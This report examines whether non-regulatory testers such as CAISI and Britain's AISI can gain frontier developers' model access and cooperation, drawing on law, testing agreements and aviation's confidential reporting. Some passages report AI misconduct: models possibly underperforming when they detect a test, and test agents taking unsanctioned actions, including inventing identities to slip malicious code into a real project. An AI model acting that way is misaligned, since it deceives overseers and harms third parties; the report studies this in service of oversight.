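# Whether a non-regulatory standards body can secure frontier AI developers' access and compliance

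## What a non-regulatory standards body is and what it needs from AI developers

A non-regulatory body is a public body that measures, tests or advises but cannot issue binding rules, impose penalties or block a product. The United States and Britain both use such bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the Department of Commerce. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither body has a legal right to examine the unreleased models of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so each needs the developer's consent to see a model before release and the developer's cooperation again if testing finds a fault.

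### What the law lets NIST do

NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency", and its founding statute of 1901 fits that description. In 1988 Congress gave the institute its present name and a longer statement of purpose, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the federal government's edition of the law. NIST's purpose is to make American industry more competitive and to provide the measurements, calibrations and quality checks that underpin commerce, reliable products and public safety.

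NIST's governing statute, as published in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), lists thirteen functions and thirty-two activities, on subjects from physical constants to fire-resistant building materials. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops methods for testing materials, equipment and systems, and advises government and industry on technical problems. It also works with companies, other agencies and foreign governments on voluntary consensus standards, which are technical specifications that the interested parties agree on and nobody has to adopt. It may sign contracts for this work, including joint research agreements with private firms.

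The list allows NIST to "certify" measurement standards, measuring apparatus and reference materials (samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments), but not to approve products for sale. It also gives NIST no power to write binding rules for industry, to fine or license companies, to recall their products or, more relevant to AI, to demand a product for testing.

The looser phrases in NIST's statute would be hard to read as a power to compel inspections. Congress authorized "all actions necessary and appropriate", but only to accomplish the purposes of the chapter, which are measurement and help to industry. The catch-all at the end of the list covers only activities "similar to" the ones before it. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists another authority, elsewhere in the code, for dealing with the proliferation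 of weights, measures and quantities in consumer goods. Under it, NIST may only request that manufacturers take part in a voluntary standard.

The section on AI that Congress added to NIST's governing law in January 2021 follows the older pattern. The text on GovInfo requires NIST to work on technical standards for trustworthy AI and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which cannot require anyone to use specific technology products. NIST must also write guidance on voluntary data sharing between industry, research centers and federal agencies. A 2022 amendment allows NIST to set up testbeds that examine how AI systems fail or come under attack, which is the closest the section comes to CAISI's current work. The section does not mention CAISI or give NIST a right to test a company's model before release.

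The statute, as published by Justia, bars every federal, state, tribal and local agency from regulating anyone with information that companies give NIST for its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. This protection covers only that program. The AI section has no equivalent, so an AI developer that hands over a damaging test result would have to look for protection in other laws or in its own agreement.

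Some NIST standards are mandatory for federal agencies, as IEEE's *Nist Standards* notes, while state governments and private organizations mostly adopt them by choice. A NIST standard is binding only when another law or authority makes it so.

### CAISI and AISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and mission on June 3, 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." At an awards ceremony a week earlier, he had described a place where people could ask whether a model was safe and said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

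CAISI's tasks under its new name are closer to the old institute's than the rhetoric suggests. It is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, emphasizing "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors in them, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. Its mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a measurement laboratory that may reassure developers.

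The center's name has since changed again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center's official title is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and by October 28 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was calling it "recently renamed". Little changed besides the wording. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nearly copies the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the more useful name because it appears on the center's May 2026 testing agreements and many of its published evaluations.

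Only Congress can amend the statute underlying NIST, but a cabinet secretary changed CAISI's name and mission in 2025 with an announcement. A developer deciding how much confidential information to share with CAISI therefore has to consider how a later secretary might change it.

The closest comparison is AISI, which the British government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argues that the state needed its own testers because private companies were running most of the tests of the most advanced models on their own products, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only governments hold. The paper also states that the institute is "not a regulator", takes no responsibility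 for release decisions, and does not declare any system safe.

AISI is a research and testing organization, not a standards body, although it contributes to standards work at international organizations, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It belongs in the comparison because, like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers and has to get models from many of the same companies. Its experience is good evidence about access and about whether developers fix the problems a tester finds, but much weaker evidence about whether writing standards makes companies more willing to deal with a body.

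### Five things a tester may want

People who argue over whether CAISI needs "authority" often have different powers in mind. A tester may want to use a model, or to learn things that using it won't reveal, such as how the developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found. It may also want to publish its results, get the product changed, or stop a release. A law could grant any one of these powers without the others, and NIST's statute grants one.

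| What a tester may want | What NIST has by law |
|---|---|
| Access to a model | No right to it; NIST may sign a contract with a willing developer |
| Information about the model | No right to it; NIST may ask, and may write guidance on voluntary sharing |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, for data that matter to science, engineering, industry or the public and are not available elsewhere |
| Changes to the product | NIST may advise |
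| Power to stop a release | None |

The one "yes" is weaker than it looks, because NIST may contract "on such terms as it may determine appropriate". A developer can ask for confidentiality as a condition of access, and NIST can agree. NIST's legal freedom to publish is most secure when it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. For example, NIST's list of CAISI's work includes assessments of Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight models, meaning that the developer has posted the model for anyone to download, so CAISI could test them without asking.

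The position is nearly the reverse for an unreleased American model. CAISI has no right to access, but it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, and these are literally voluntary. If CAISI reports a serious weakness and the developer disagrees or is in a hurry, CAISI can take no further step of its own. Several bills in Congress would add powers, and the effect of each would depend greatly on which row of the table it fills.

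### Levels of model access

Access itself comes in degrees, and the degree decides which questions a tester can answer.

The lowest level of access lets a tester type in questions, as a customer would, and read the replies. This is enough to find out how the product behaves in ordinary use, which a tester could not learn from the developer's written assurances alone. For example, Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISI under a joint research agreement. According to FedScoop, the test consists of 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and Scale has run about 30 frontier models on it. Even when the models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they answered it in most scenarios.

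However, a tester learns very little about a model's ability from a refusal. A model that declines to plan a cyberattack may be incapable of it, or it may be highly capable but held back by a safeguard that an attacker will soon get past. To find out which, the tester needs a version with reduced safeguards, one that the developer has not trained to refuse or has stripped of the filters that block dangerous requests. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI such versions. This is probably the most important increase in access for national security work, where the concern is what a hostile and patient user could eventually extract.

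The standards body also needs reasoning records, the long working notes that many current models write before they answer. Customers may see only a summary of these notes. Suppose a model with its safeguards off does badly on a test of biological knowledge. It may not know the material, or it may have worked out that it was being tested and held back. The wrong answers can look identical in both cases, but the notes may mention the test's likely purpose. A suspicious passage is a strong reason to look further, but a clean record proves little because models do not always write down what drives their answers.

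The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together with some software they make up the model. A tester who has them can measure the model's internal activity and retrain it, for example to find out how hard it would be for a thief to remove the safeguards by further training. A developer can also let testers retrain the model on its own servers, which answers part of that question. A version that the developer has already unlocked shows what the model can do without safeguards, but not how much effort an outsider would need to remove them. Weights also let a government run secret tests on its own machines, without sending the questions to a company. They are what a developer has most reason to withhold, because nobody can recall a leaked copy.

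Internal documents include training logs, the results of the company's own tests, incident reports and the minutes of release decisions. If CAISI finds a dangerous flaw, these documents can show whether the developer's staff found it first and what they decided to do, which no amount of testing can establish, even with access to the model's weights. This information matters most to anyone asking whether a company keeps its own safety promises.

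So a higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. Anybody can download GLM-5.2's weights without seeing any of Z.ai's records, and a developer could open its files to an inspector who never uses a model. For the closed American models, which developers can withhold, CAISI or AISI has to obtain every level above the customer's view by agreement.

One view is that having no power to punish helps a tester, because developers will more readily show their most sensitive systems and admit their faults to a body that cannot use either against them. The opposing view is that a tester that needs developers' permission sees only what they are content to show, and could lose even that access when a finding would harm them most.

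## What developers give testers under voluntary agreements

### The agreement

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two testing agreements on August 29, 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, and would work with both companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. The announcement does not define "major", which may leave developers some room to withhold a small model or a modest update.

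A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described both companies' memoranda as not legally binding. If OpenAI had withheld a new model, NIST could have complained but probably could not have sued for access. Anthropic also could not rely on its memorandum alone to make the government keep its secrets. The companies may have signed separate, binding confidentiality contracts, but NIST mentioned none.

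In 2024, NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's executive order on AI and on promises that leading developers had made to the Biden White House. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the partnerships continued. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. In the same announcement, NIST reported that it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships", almost certainly the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI gained or lost access.

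Meta was the only large American developer still without an agreement, which no law required it to sign. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that Meta's policy team was in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department in June 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on the White House's call for Meta to submit its models, and the remark in the title suggests that a deal was near. No signature seems to have been made public by early December 2026, so Meta's status is unclear.

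### Delivery, testing and feedback

Useful testing also depends on which version of the model the developer gives CAISI. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it doesn't say how often they refuse, or whether CAISI uses these versions on the developer's servers or receives a copy of the weights.

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are rooms and computer networks the government has cleared for secret material. Some test questions need this protection because, for example, anyone who read a good test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon could learn which steps the government considers hard. CAISI could keep such questions secret by running a copy of the weights on government machines, or by using a part of the developer's system that the government had cleared. NIST has not said which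 method it uses.

Classified testing makes it harder to give developers feedback. CAISI may warn a company that its model can provide too much information about a weapon, but most of the engineers who could fix the problem will lack the clearance to see the test questions. They would have to work from a general description of the fault and wait for CAISI to test the repaired model.

Evaluators from other parts of the government may join CAISI's testing. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. This arrangement is sensible because a measurement laboratory cannot be expected to employ its own weapons designers, but it means that a developer that signs with CAISI may also be showing its model to agencies with different responsibilities. The results may also reach the White House.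 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to one of its offices.

The stated purpose of the feedback has shifted since 2024. The American institute originally planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, in close collaboration with Britain's AISI. In 2026, NIST still listed product improvements as a purpose, but it also listed helping the government understand what models can do and the state of international competition in AI. An evaluation could serve that second purpose even if the developer changed nothing.

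CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first memoranda. This is a respectable pace for a small center, but the evaluations could cover nearly all the important releases or only a modest fraction of them. NIST did not break the count down by company or by whether CAISI tested the model before or after release, and several evaluations may concern the same model. It also did not estimate how many important models were released untested.

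### The terms that remain private

NIST has described the agreements in two announcements but does not appear to have published their texts. The announcements cover only some of the terms that a developer and a tester would need to settle.

| Term | What NIST disclosed in 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after release, with no minimum number of days |
| Depth of access | Versions with reduced or no safeguards, "frequently"; nothing about weights, reasoning records or internal documents |
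| Place of testing | Classified environments are possible |
| Participants | Evaluators from across government |
| Duration of the agreement | Nothing |
| Notice before either side leaves | Nothing |
| CAISI's right to publish | Nothing |

The number of days testers get before launch, which is missing from the table, may matter as much as anything in it. "Pre-deployment evaluation" can mean two days of access or a month. In two days, a tester can run a set of prepared questions but will hardly have time to follow up a strange answer, build a new test or check a fix, all of which it could do in a month.

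The Congressional Research Service found that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, but this does not mean they banned publication. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so developers have accepted publication at least sometimes. When a report does not appear, outsiders cannot tell why. CAISI may have found nothing or found something it had to classify, or the developer may have objected.

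Some of this secrecy is justified, because CAISI would help attackers if it published a working method for getting past a model's safeguards before the developer had fixed it. Attackers would probably gain much less from knowing how long an agreement lasts or how much notice a company must give before leaving. The government has also been secretive about the separate testing framework that Executive Order 14409 called for in June 2026. The White House finished it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

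### What Britain receives

The best public statement about British access comes from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. He told Parliament on July 8, 2026 that AISI already gets pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Narayan was defending the voluntary system, though he did not rule out a law, and "recent" and "core" can be read broadly or narrowly. Still, he made a fairly specific claim to Parliament, so AISI probably sees the main models of these three leading developers before their customers do. His list does not include Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

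Testers may also be given either the bare model or an agent, which is a model connected to software tools, passwords and the internet so that it can carry out tasks. Companies increasingly sell agents. eWeek points out that a future testing law would have to specify which of the two the tester examines, and a voluntary agreement has to specify this too. A tester who sees only the bare model may find that it describes an attack correctly, but would still not know whether the model could carry one out when connected to tools.

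### A test that needed deep access

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, shows much more clearly what testers can do when a developer cooperates. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, so they are better evidence of how deep AISI's access was than of when it got that access.

The test took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or models can practice attacks without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small company with weak defenses. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) calls the newest range, Zero Energy, AISI's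 hardest so far. Its designers gave it stronger security and did not plant a way in. The aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use an attack path by itself in a network whose security design had passed a review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security company. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and is divided into three zones for corporate work, management and research. Each zone has its own Windows accounts and administrators, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the next. The defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software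 that monitors the computers for attacks.

Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no account in any of the three zones. It had to take control of the Windows computers in the research zone and prove it by recovering the scrambled password that Windows stores for that zone's built-in administrator. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints about how to reach it.

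Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 successful runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in the title cannot be the typical time. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs at $168 come to roughly $2,000, which is surely much less than it cost to design and build the network. For a public tester, computing time may therefore be a minor concern compared with finding skilled staff and getting the developer's permission.

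AISI needed that permission because the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. This let AISI watch the models form hypotheses, design experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools, instead of recording refusals. It had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Because the safeguards were off, a separate test would be needed to measure how well they work for the public.

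AISI attached many caveats, describing some conditions that helped the models and others that made their task harder. No security staff were watching the network, the computers lacked the latest security updates, and Windows protections for login secrets held in memory were off because they worked badly inside the simulation. But the network was also small and tidy, with no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that gives attackers a way into many real companies. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

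The most awkward caveat is that an error in the range's router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services, and the servers that control logins, straight from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing computers first, so the test does not show that either model could have got through the whole network as designed.

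The result should still count, because real networks contain router errors too, and noticing an unplanned one is close to what the range was supposed to measure. The models also had a lot left to do after getting past the router. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same error, its failures suggest that the error alone was not enough for success. The result suggests that the Astra models can find and exploit unplanned weaknesses in a fairly well defended network, but their ability to get in from outside is less certain.

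A tester that receives models without safeguards also has to contain them, which AISI had trouble doing a few months earlier. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, it ran 122 cyber tests with agents that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to eWeek, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm outside the tests. Even a developer that fully trusts the tester's intentions has reason to ask about such incidents before it provides a model without safeguards.

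### Models that CAISI can test without asking

CAISI doesn't have to negotiate with developers to test open-weight models, such as the several DeepSeek models that NIST says CAISI has evaluated. It can retrain such a model to remove its refusals instead of asking the developer for an unlocked version. It doesn't have to work around a launch date, and the developer cannot end the test.

The main drawback is that CAISI gets the model when everyone else does, so its findings can inform users and the government but cannot lead to a repair before release. A later repair reaches only the people who switch to the new version, and the old copies keep working. The company's own chat service may also run the model with extra filters, so test results from the downloaded file may not apply to the service most people use.

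The public record could also become lopsided if CAISI publishes freely about Chinese open-weight models but needs consent to publish about unreleased American ones. A critical assessment of a DeepSeek model does not show that an American rival would have done better unless CAISI gave both models the same tests and published both results. Some readers will suspect CAISI of favoring American developers, but anyone with enough computing power can check its results on an open-weight model by downloading the model and repeating the tests. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model that its developer has not released.

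### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST started another testing program, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It is public and open to anyone, but it still depends on consent. NIST (2026) calls it "volunteer testing" and requires every participant to accept a participation agreement. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the program, not CAISI.

Some organizations in the program supply a task and a dataset they have kept private, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them all with the same measures. Keeping the data private matters because developers train models on enormous quantities of text and images from the internet. A model that has already seen a published test may do well on it from memory, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new material.

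NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks as controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), sorting out variants in human genomes, and recognizing emergencies in images. In each, a model receives text and an image and has to reply in text. The genome test has 10,000 trials, the emergency test 3,000, and the quantum dot test 641. These tasks are useful to scientists and emergency services, but they have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons, so a government would not learn much from the scores about whether a model is dangerous.

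AITE's terms are nearly the opposite of what is known about CAISI's agreements. NIST posts results for every submitted system, along with the name of the organization that submitted it. The leaderboard will list each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, NIST handles the models and data themselves as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is not secret but that agencies must safeguard. A developer knows these terms before it decides to take part.

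It is too early to tell whether leading developers will accept these conditions. NIST (2026) launched the program with results from a single model and plans to take only a very limited number of further models and tests in the first of four phases. NIST lists that model as "Example Model 1" and marks it as open source, so its inclusion does not show that any company was willing to submit a closed model. In return, NIST offers a free, neutral comparison with competitors on unfamiliar data, which may well attract a company that expects to rank near the top. A company has a less obvious reason to volunteer for a public test it expects to fail, particularly if the test covers cyberattacks instead of quantum dots.

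## Why a body without enforcement powers may be trusted with more

A developer has even less reason to volunteer for a test it expects to fail if the tester can fine it for failing. People who want to keep AISI and CAISI out of regulation therefore argue that these bodies could lose some of their current access if they gained the power to punish.

### What a developer gains from a powerless tester

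Suppose a company's engineers suspect that their new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. If they take the problem to CAISI, it can confirm the danger and suggest a fix, but it cannot fine the company or delay the launch. A regulator might do both, so the company's lawyers would probably tell the engineers to answer the regulator's questions truthfully and volunteer nothing more. CAISI should therefore hear about such problems sooner than a regulator would, perhaps while the engineers are still unsure.

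The developer also has secrets to protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of models and their use as weapons among the dangers that secure access has to guard against. A lack of legal powers doesn't keep hackers out of a tester's computers, but it does make discretion easier, because a regulator that punishes a company usually has to give its reasons and defend them on appeal, which can make technical details public. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

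In return, the developer gets expert help, including tests based on state secrets, which it could not get by hiring good hackers. AISI's senior staff include a former top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's intelligence and cyber agency. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers would rather learn about from AISI than from criminals who exploit them.

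Who controls the result also matters. OpenAI would be unlikely to let Google examine an unreleased model, and competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what the two companies can tell each other anyway. For this reason, the UK government suggested in 2023 that its new institute could act as a trusted intermediary. A government laboratory has no competing model to sell. If it is also not a regulator, the developer need not fear that it chose a harsh test to justify a penalty.

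Only some of these advantages depend on the tester's lack of powers. A regulator could hire the same experts, and it has no competing model to sell either. Some evidence suggests that expertise attracted developers to AISI. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits AISI's recruitment from Google DeepMind and other leading developers with helping to build companies' trust. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". Those officials were praising their own institute, but if they were right, a skilled tester might gain powers without losing much access. AISI has had skilled staff and no powers from the start, so we cannot tell from its record which mattered more.

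### The Tony Blair Institute's case

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that making AISI a regulator would undermine the trusted position that lets it work productively with industry. The institute, a policy organization founded by the former prime minister, published the paper while the government was drafting an AI bill. It wanted Parliament to make AISI an independent technical body with its own statute, modeled on NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

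Under this plan, AISI would develop tests and standards, monitor whether companies complied with any binding rules, and report the results publicly. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcing, and a new one might join them later. In the meantime, ministers could penalize companies based on AISI's evidence. The paper concedes that companies in other industries have often ignored voluntary codes when nobody monitored and enforced them.

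The proposal about ministers is hard to reconcile with the argument for candor. A developer that expects a minister to fine it on AISI's evidence has almost as much reason to withhold information as it would if AISI issued the fine. The Tony Blair Institute also wants AISI to pass information to regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their safety commitments. The institute would protect trade secrets, but it does not propose to stop regulators from using the information against the company that supplied it.

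The paper offers little evidence for its claim that regulatory powers would damage AISI's standing. Its footnote cites an opinion piece by one of its own authors, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (McBride, 2024), which makes a different argument. McBride worried that testing particular AI systems would be enough to draw NIST into politics, because companies and campaigners would have a reason to lobby over the results. By that reasoning, CAISI's neutrality is already at risk, even though it has no regulatory powers.

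Contributors to the Tony Blair Institute's paper included AI company staff such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and policy directors at Microsoft and Meta. According to an editor's note, contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Their involvement may make the paper a fair guide to what developers would accept, but most companies would prefer a tester that cannot fine them, whether or not they would be more candid with it.

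### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation provides a better test, because an American regulator has used a powerless body to collect confidential safety reports for fifty years.

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

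The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American air safety rules, started a program in spring 1975 to collect reports of safety incidents, but it received few. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to distrust among pilots and others who had cooperated with an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. According to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the FAA realized that people would not confide in the body that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which had no regulatory role, to act as an "honest broker".

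NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts pass on any report of a crime or accident with the sender's name attached. For all other reports, they may phone the sender with questions. They then delete anything that could identify the people involved, return the slip with the sender's name, and destroy the original report. NASA publishes many of the anonymous versions in a database and sends alerts about serious hazards to whoever can fix them.

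For example, two pilots reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them at 3,500 feet into areas where they might not clear the terrain. One of them asked at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. NASA could not have changed it alone, because ASRS has no direct authority to correct safety problems, as the *ASRS Program Briefing* acknowledges.

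Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to Eisenbraun. NASA puts the early average at about 400 a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. Some of the growth must come from online forms and from airlines that forward reports from their own systems, so it doesn't reflect trust alone. But people would be unlikely to keep admitting mistakes to NASA if it exposed them, and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

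The FAA pays for the system and also gives pilots a personal reason to use it. Its rules forbid it to use the reports in enforcement, except for those about crimes and accidents. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller who saw it, and it may then record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if all these conditions hold:

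- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who enters the wrong airspace by mistake and suspects that a controller noticed has a strong reason to write to NASA that week.

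### Independence and immunity

The FAA changed who received the reports and what protection it offered at different times, so aviation's history gives some idea of which mattered.

| Scheme | Who received reports | Protection from penalties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports, 1968–71 | FAA | Yes, until the FAA revoked it | Reports fell sharply and the FAA abandoned the scheme |
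| FAA program, 1975–76 | FAA | Probably | Few reports |
| ASRS, 1976–79 | NASA | Yes, for everyone involved in an incident | About ten times as many reports |
| ASRS since 1979 | NASA | Yes, but only for the person reporting | Reports grew to more than 10,000 a month |

The near-miss scheme suggests that immunity matters a great deal. The FAA ran it throughout, and reports dried up after the agency withdrew immunity. The 1975 program suggests that immunity may not be enough once people distrust the agency offering it. That program probably offered immunity from the start, since Eisenbraun attributes the decision to waive discipline to an FAA circular of that year. NASA's arrival then seems to have made a large difference, but the FAA also removed the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from the data, after which aviation organizations agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

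The table has no case in which an independent body receives reports while the regulator offers no immunity. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed this arrangement in 1979. NASA would still have hidden reporters' names, but the FAA would have punished any violation it learned about from other sources. Bond complained that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Pilots' and controllers' organizations also objected, and Bond accepted the narrower immunity of 1979, so nobody knows whether reporters would have trusted NASA without any immunity.

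The aviation example supports separating those who collect admissions from those who punish, but it is weak evidence for doing without a regulator. The FAA could offer immunity only because it had penalties to waive, and it had to choose to give up some of its power. James Dow, then its deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity despite a "significant bureaucratic battle", according to the pilots' association AOPA. NASA's similar reporting system for railroads also works with a regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration.

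AISI and CAISI resemble NASA in this arrangement, but no regulator has a duty like the FAA's to disregard what developers tell them. American law already gives similar protection to what companies tell NIST about cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Extending such protection to AI testing would probably encourage more candor than another promise that the tester is not a regulator.

Some of NASA's method would be hard to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are so many pilots, but if AISI reported a flaw in an unnamed American model released in November, readers would have only a few developers to guess from. ASRS also collects people's accounts of incidents and does not inspect aircraft, so its success is better evidence that people will report candidly than that companies will give access to a product. It supplements other reports that aviation rules still require. NASA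 warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, and the same caution applies to the models that developers volunteer for testing.

### A developer's choice in numbers

A small calculation shows when a tester's lack of powers should matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are arbitrary. A developer shares a model before release if

expert value + goodwill ≥ delay + leak risk + expected punishment for bad findings.

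Expert value, which is what the developer learns from the test, is worth 3 here. Goodwill, the credit it gets from the government and the public for cooperating, is worth 2. Delay to the launch subtracts 4, and the risk of a leak subtracts 0.5. If the law also penalizes developers for refusing access, avoiding the penalty is another reason to share.

| Situation | Reasons to share | Reasons to refuse | Choice |
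|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes bad findings | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | Shares |
| Expected punishment of 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5 | Refuses |
| Release race, no punishment | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | Refuses |
| Release race, penalty of 3 for refusing | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | Shares |
| Release race, both penalties | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 6 + 0.5 + 2 = 8.5 | Refuses |

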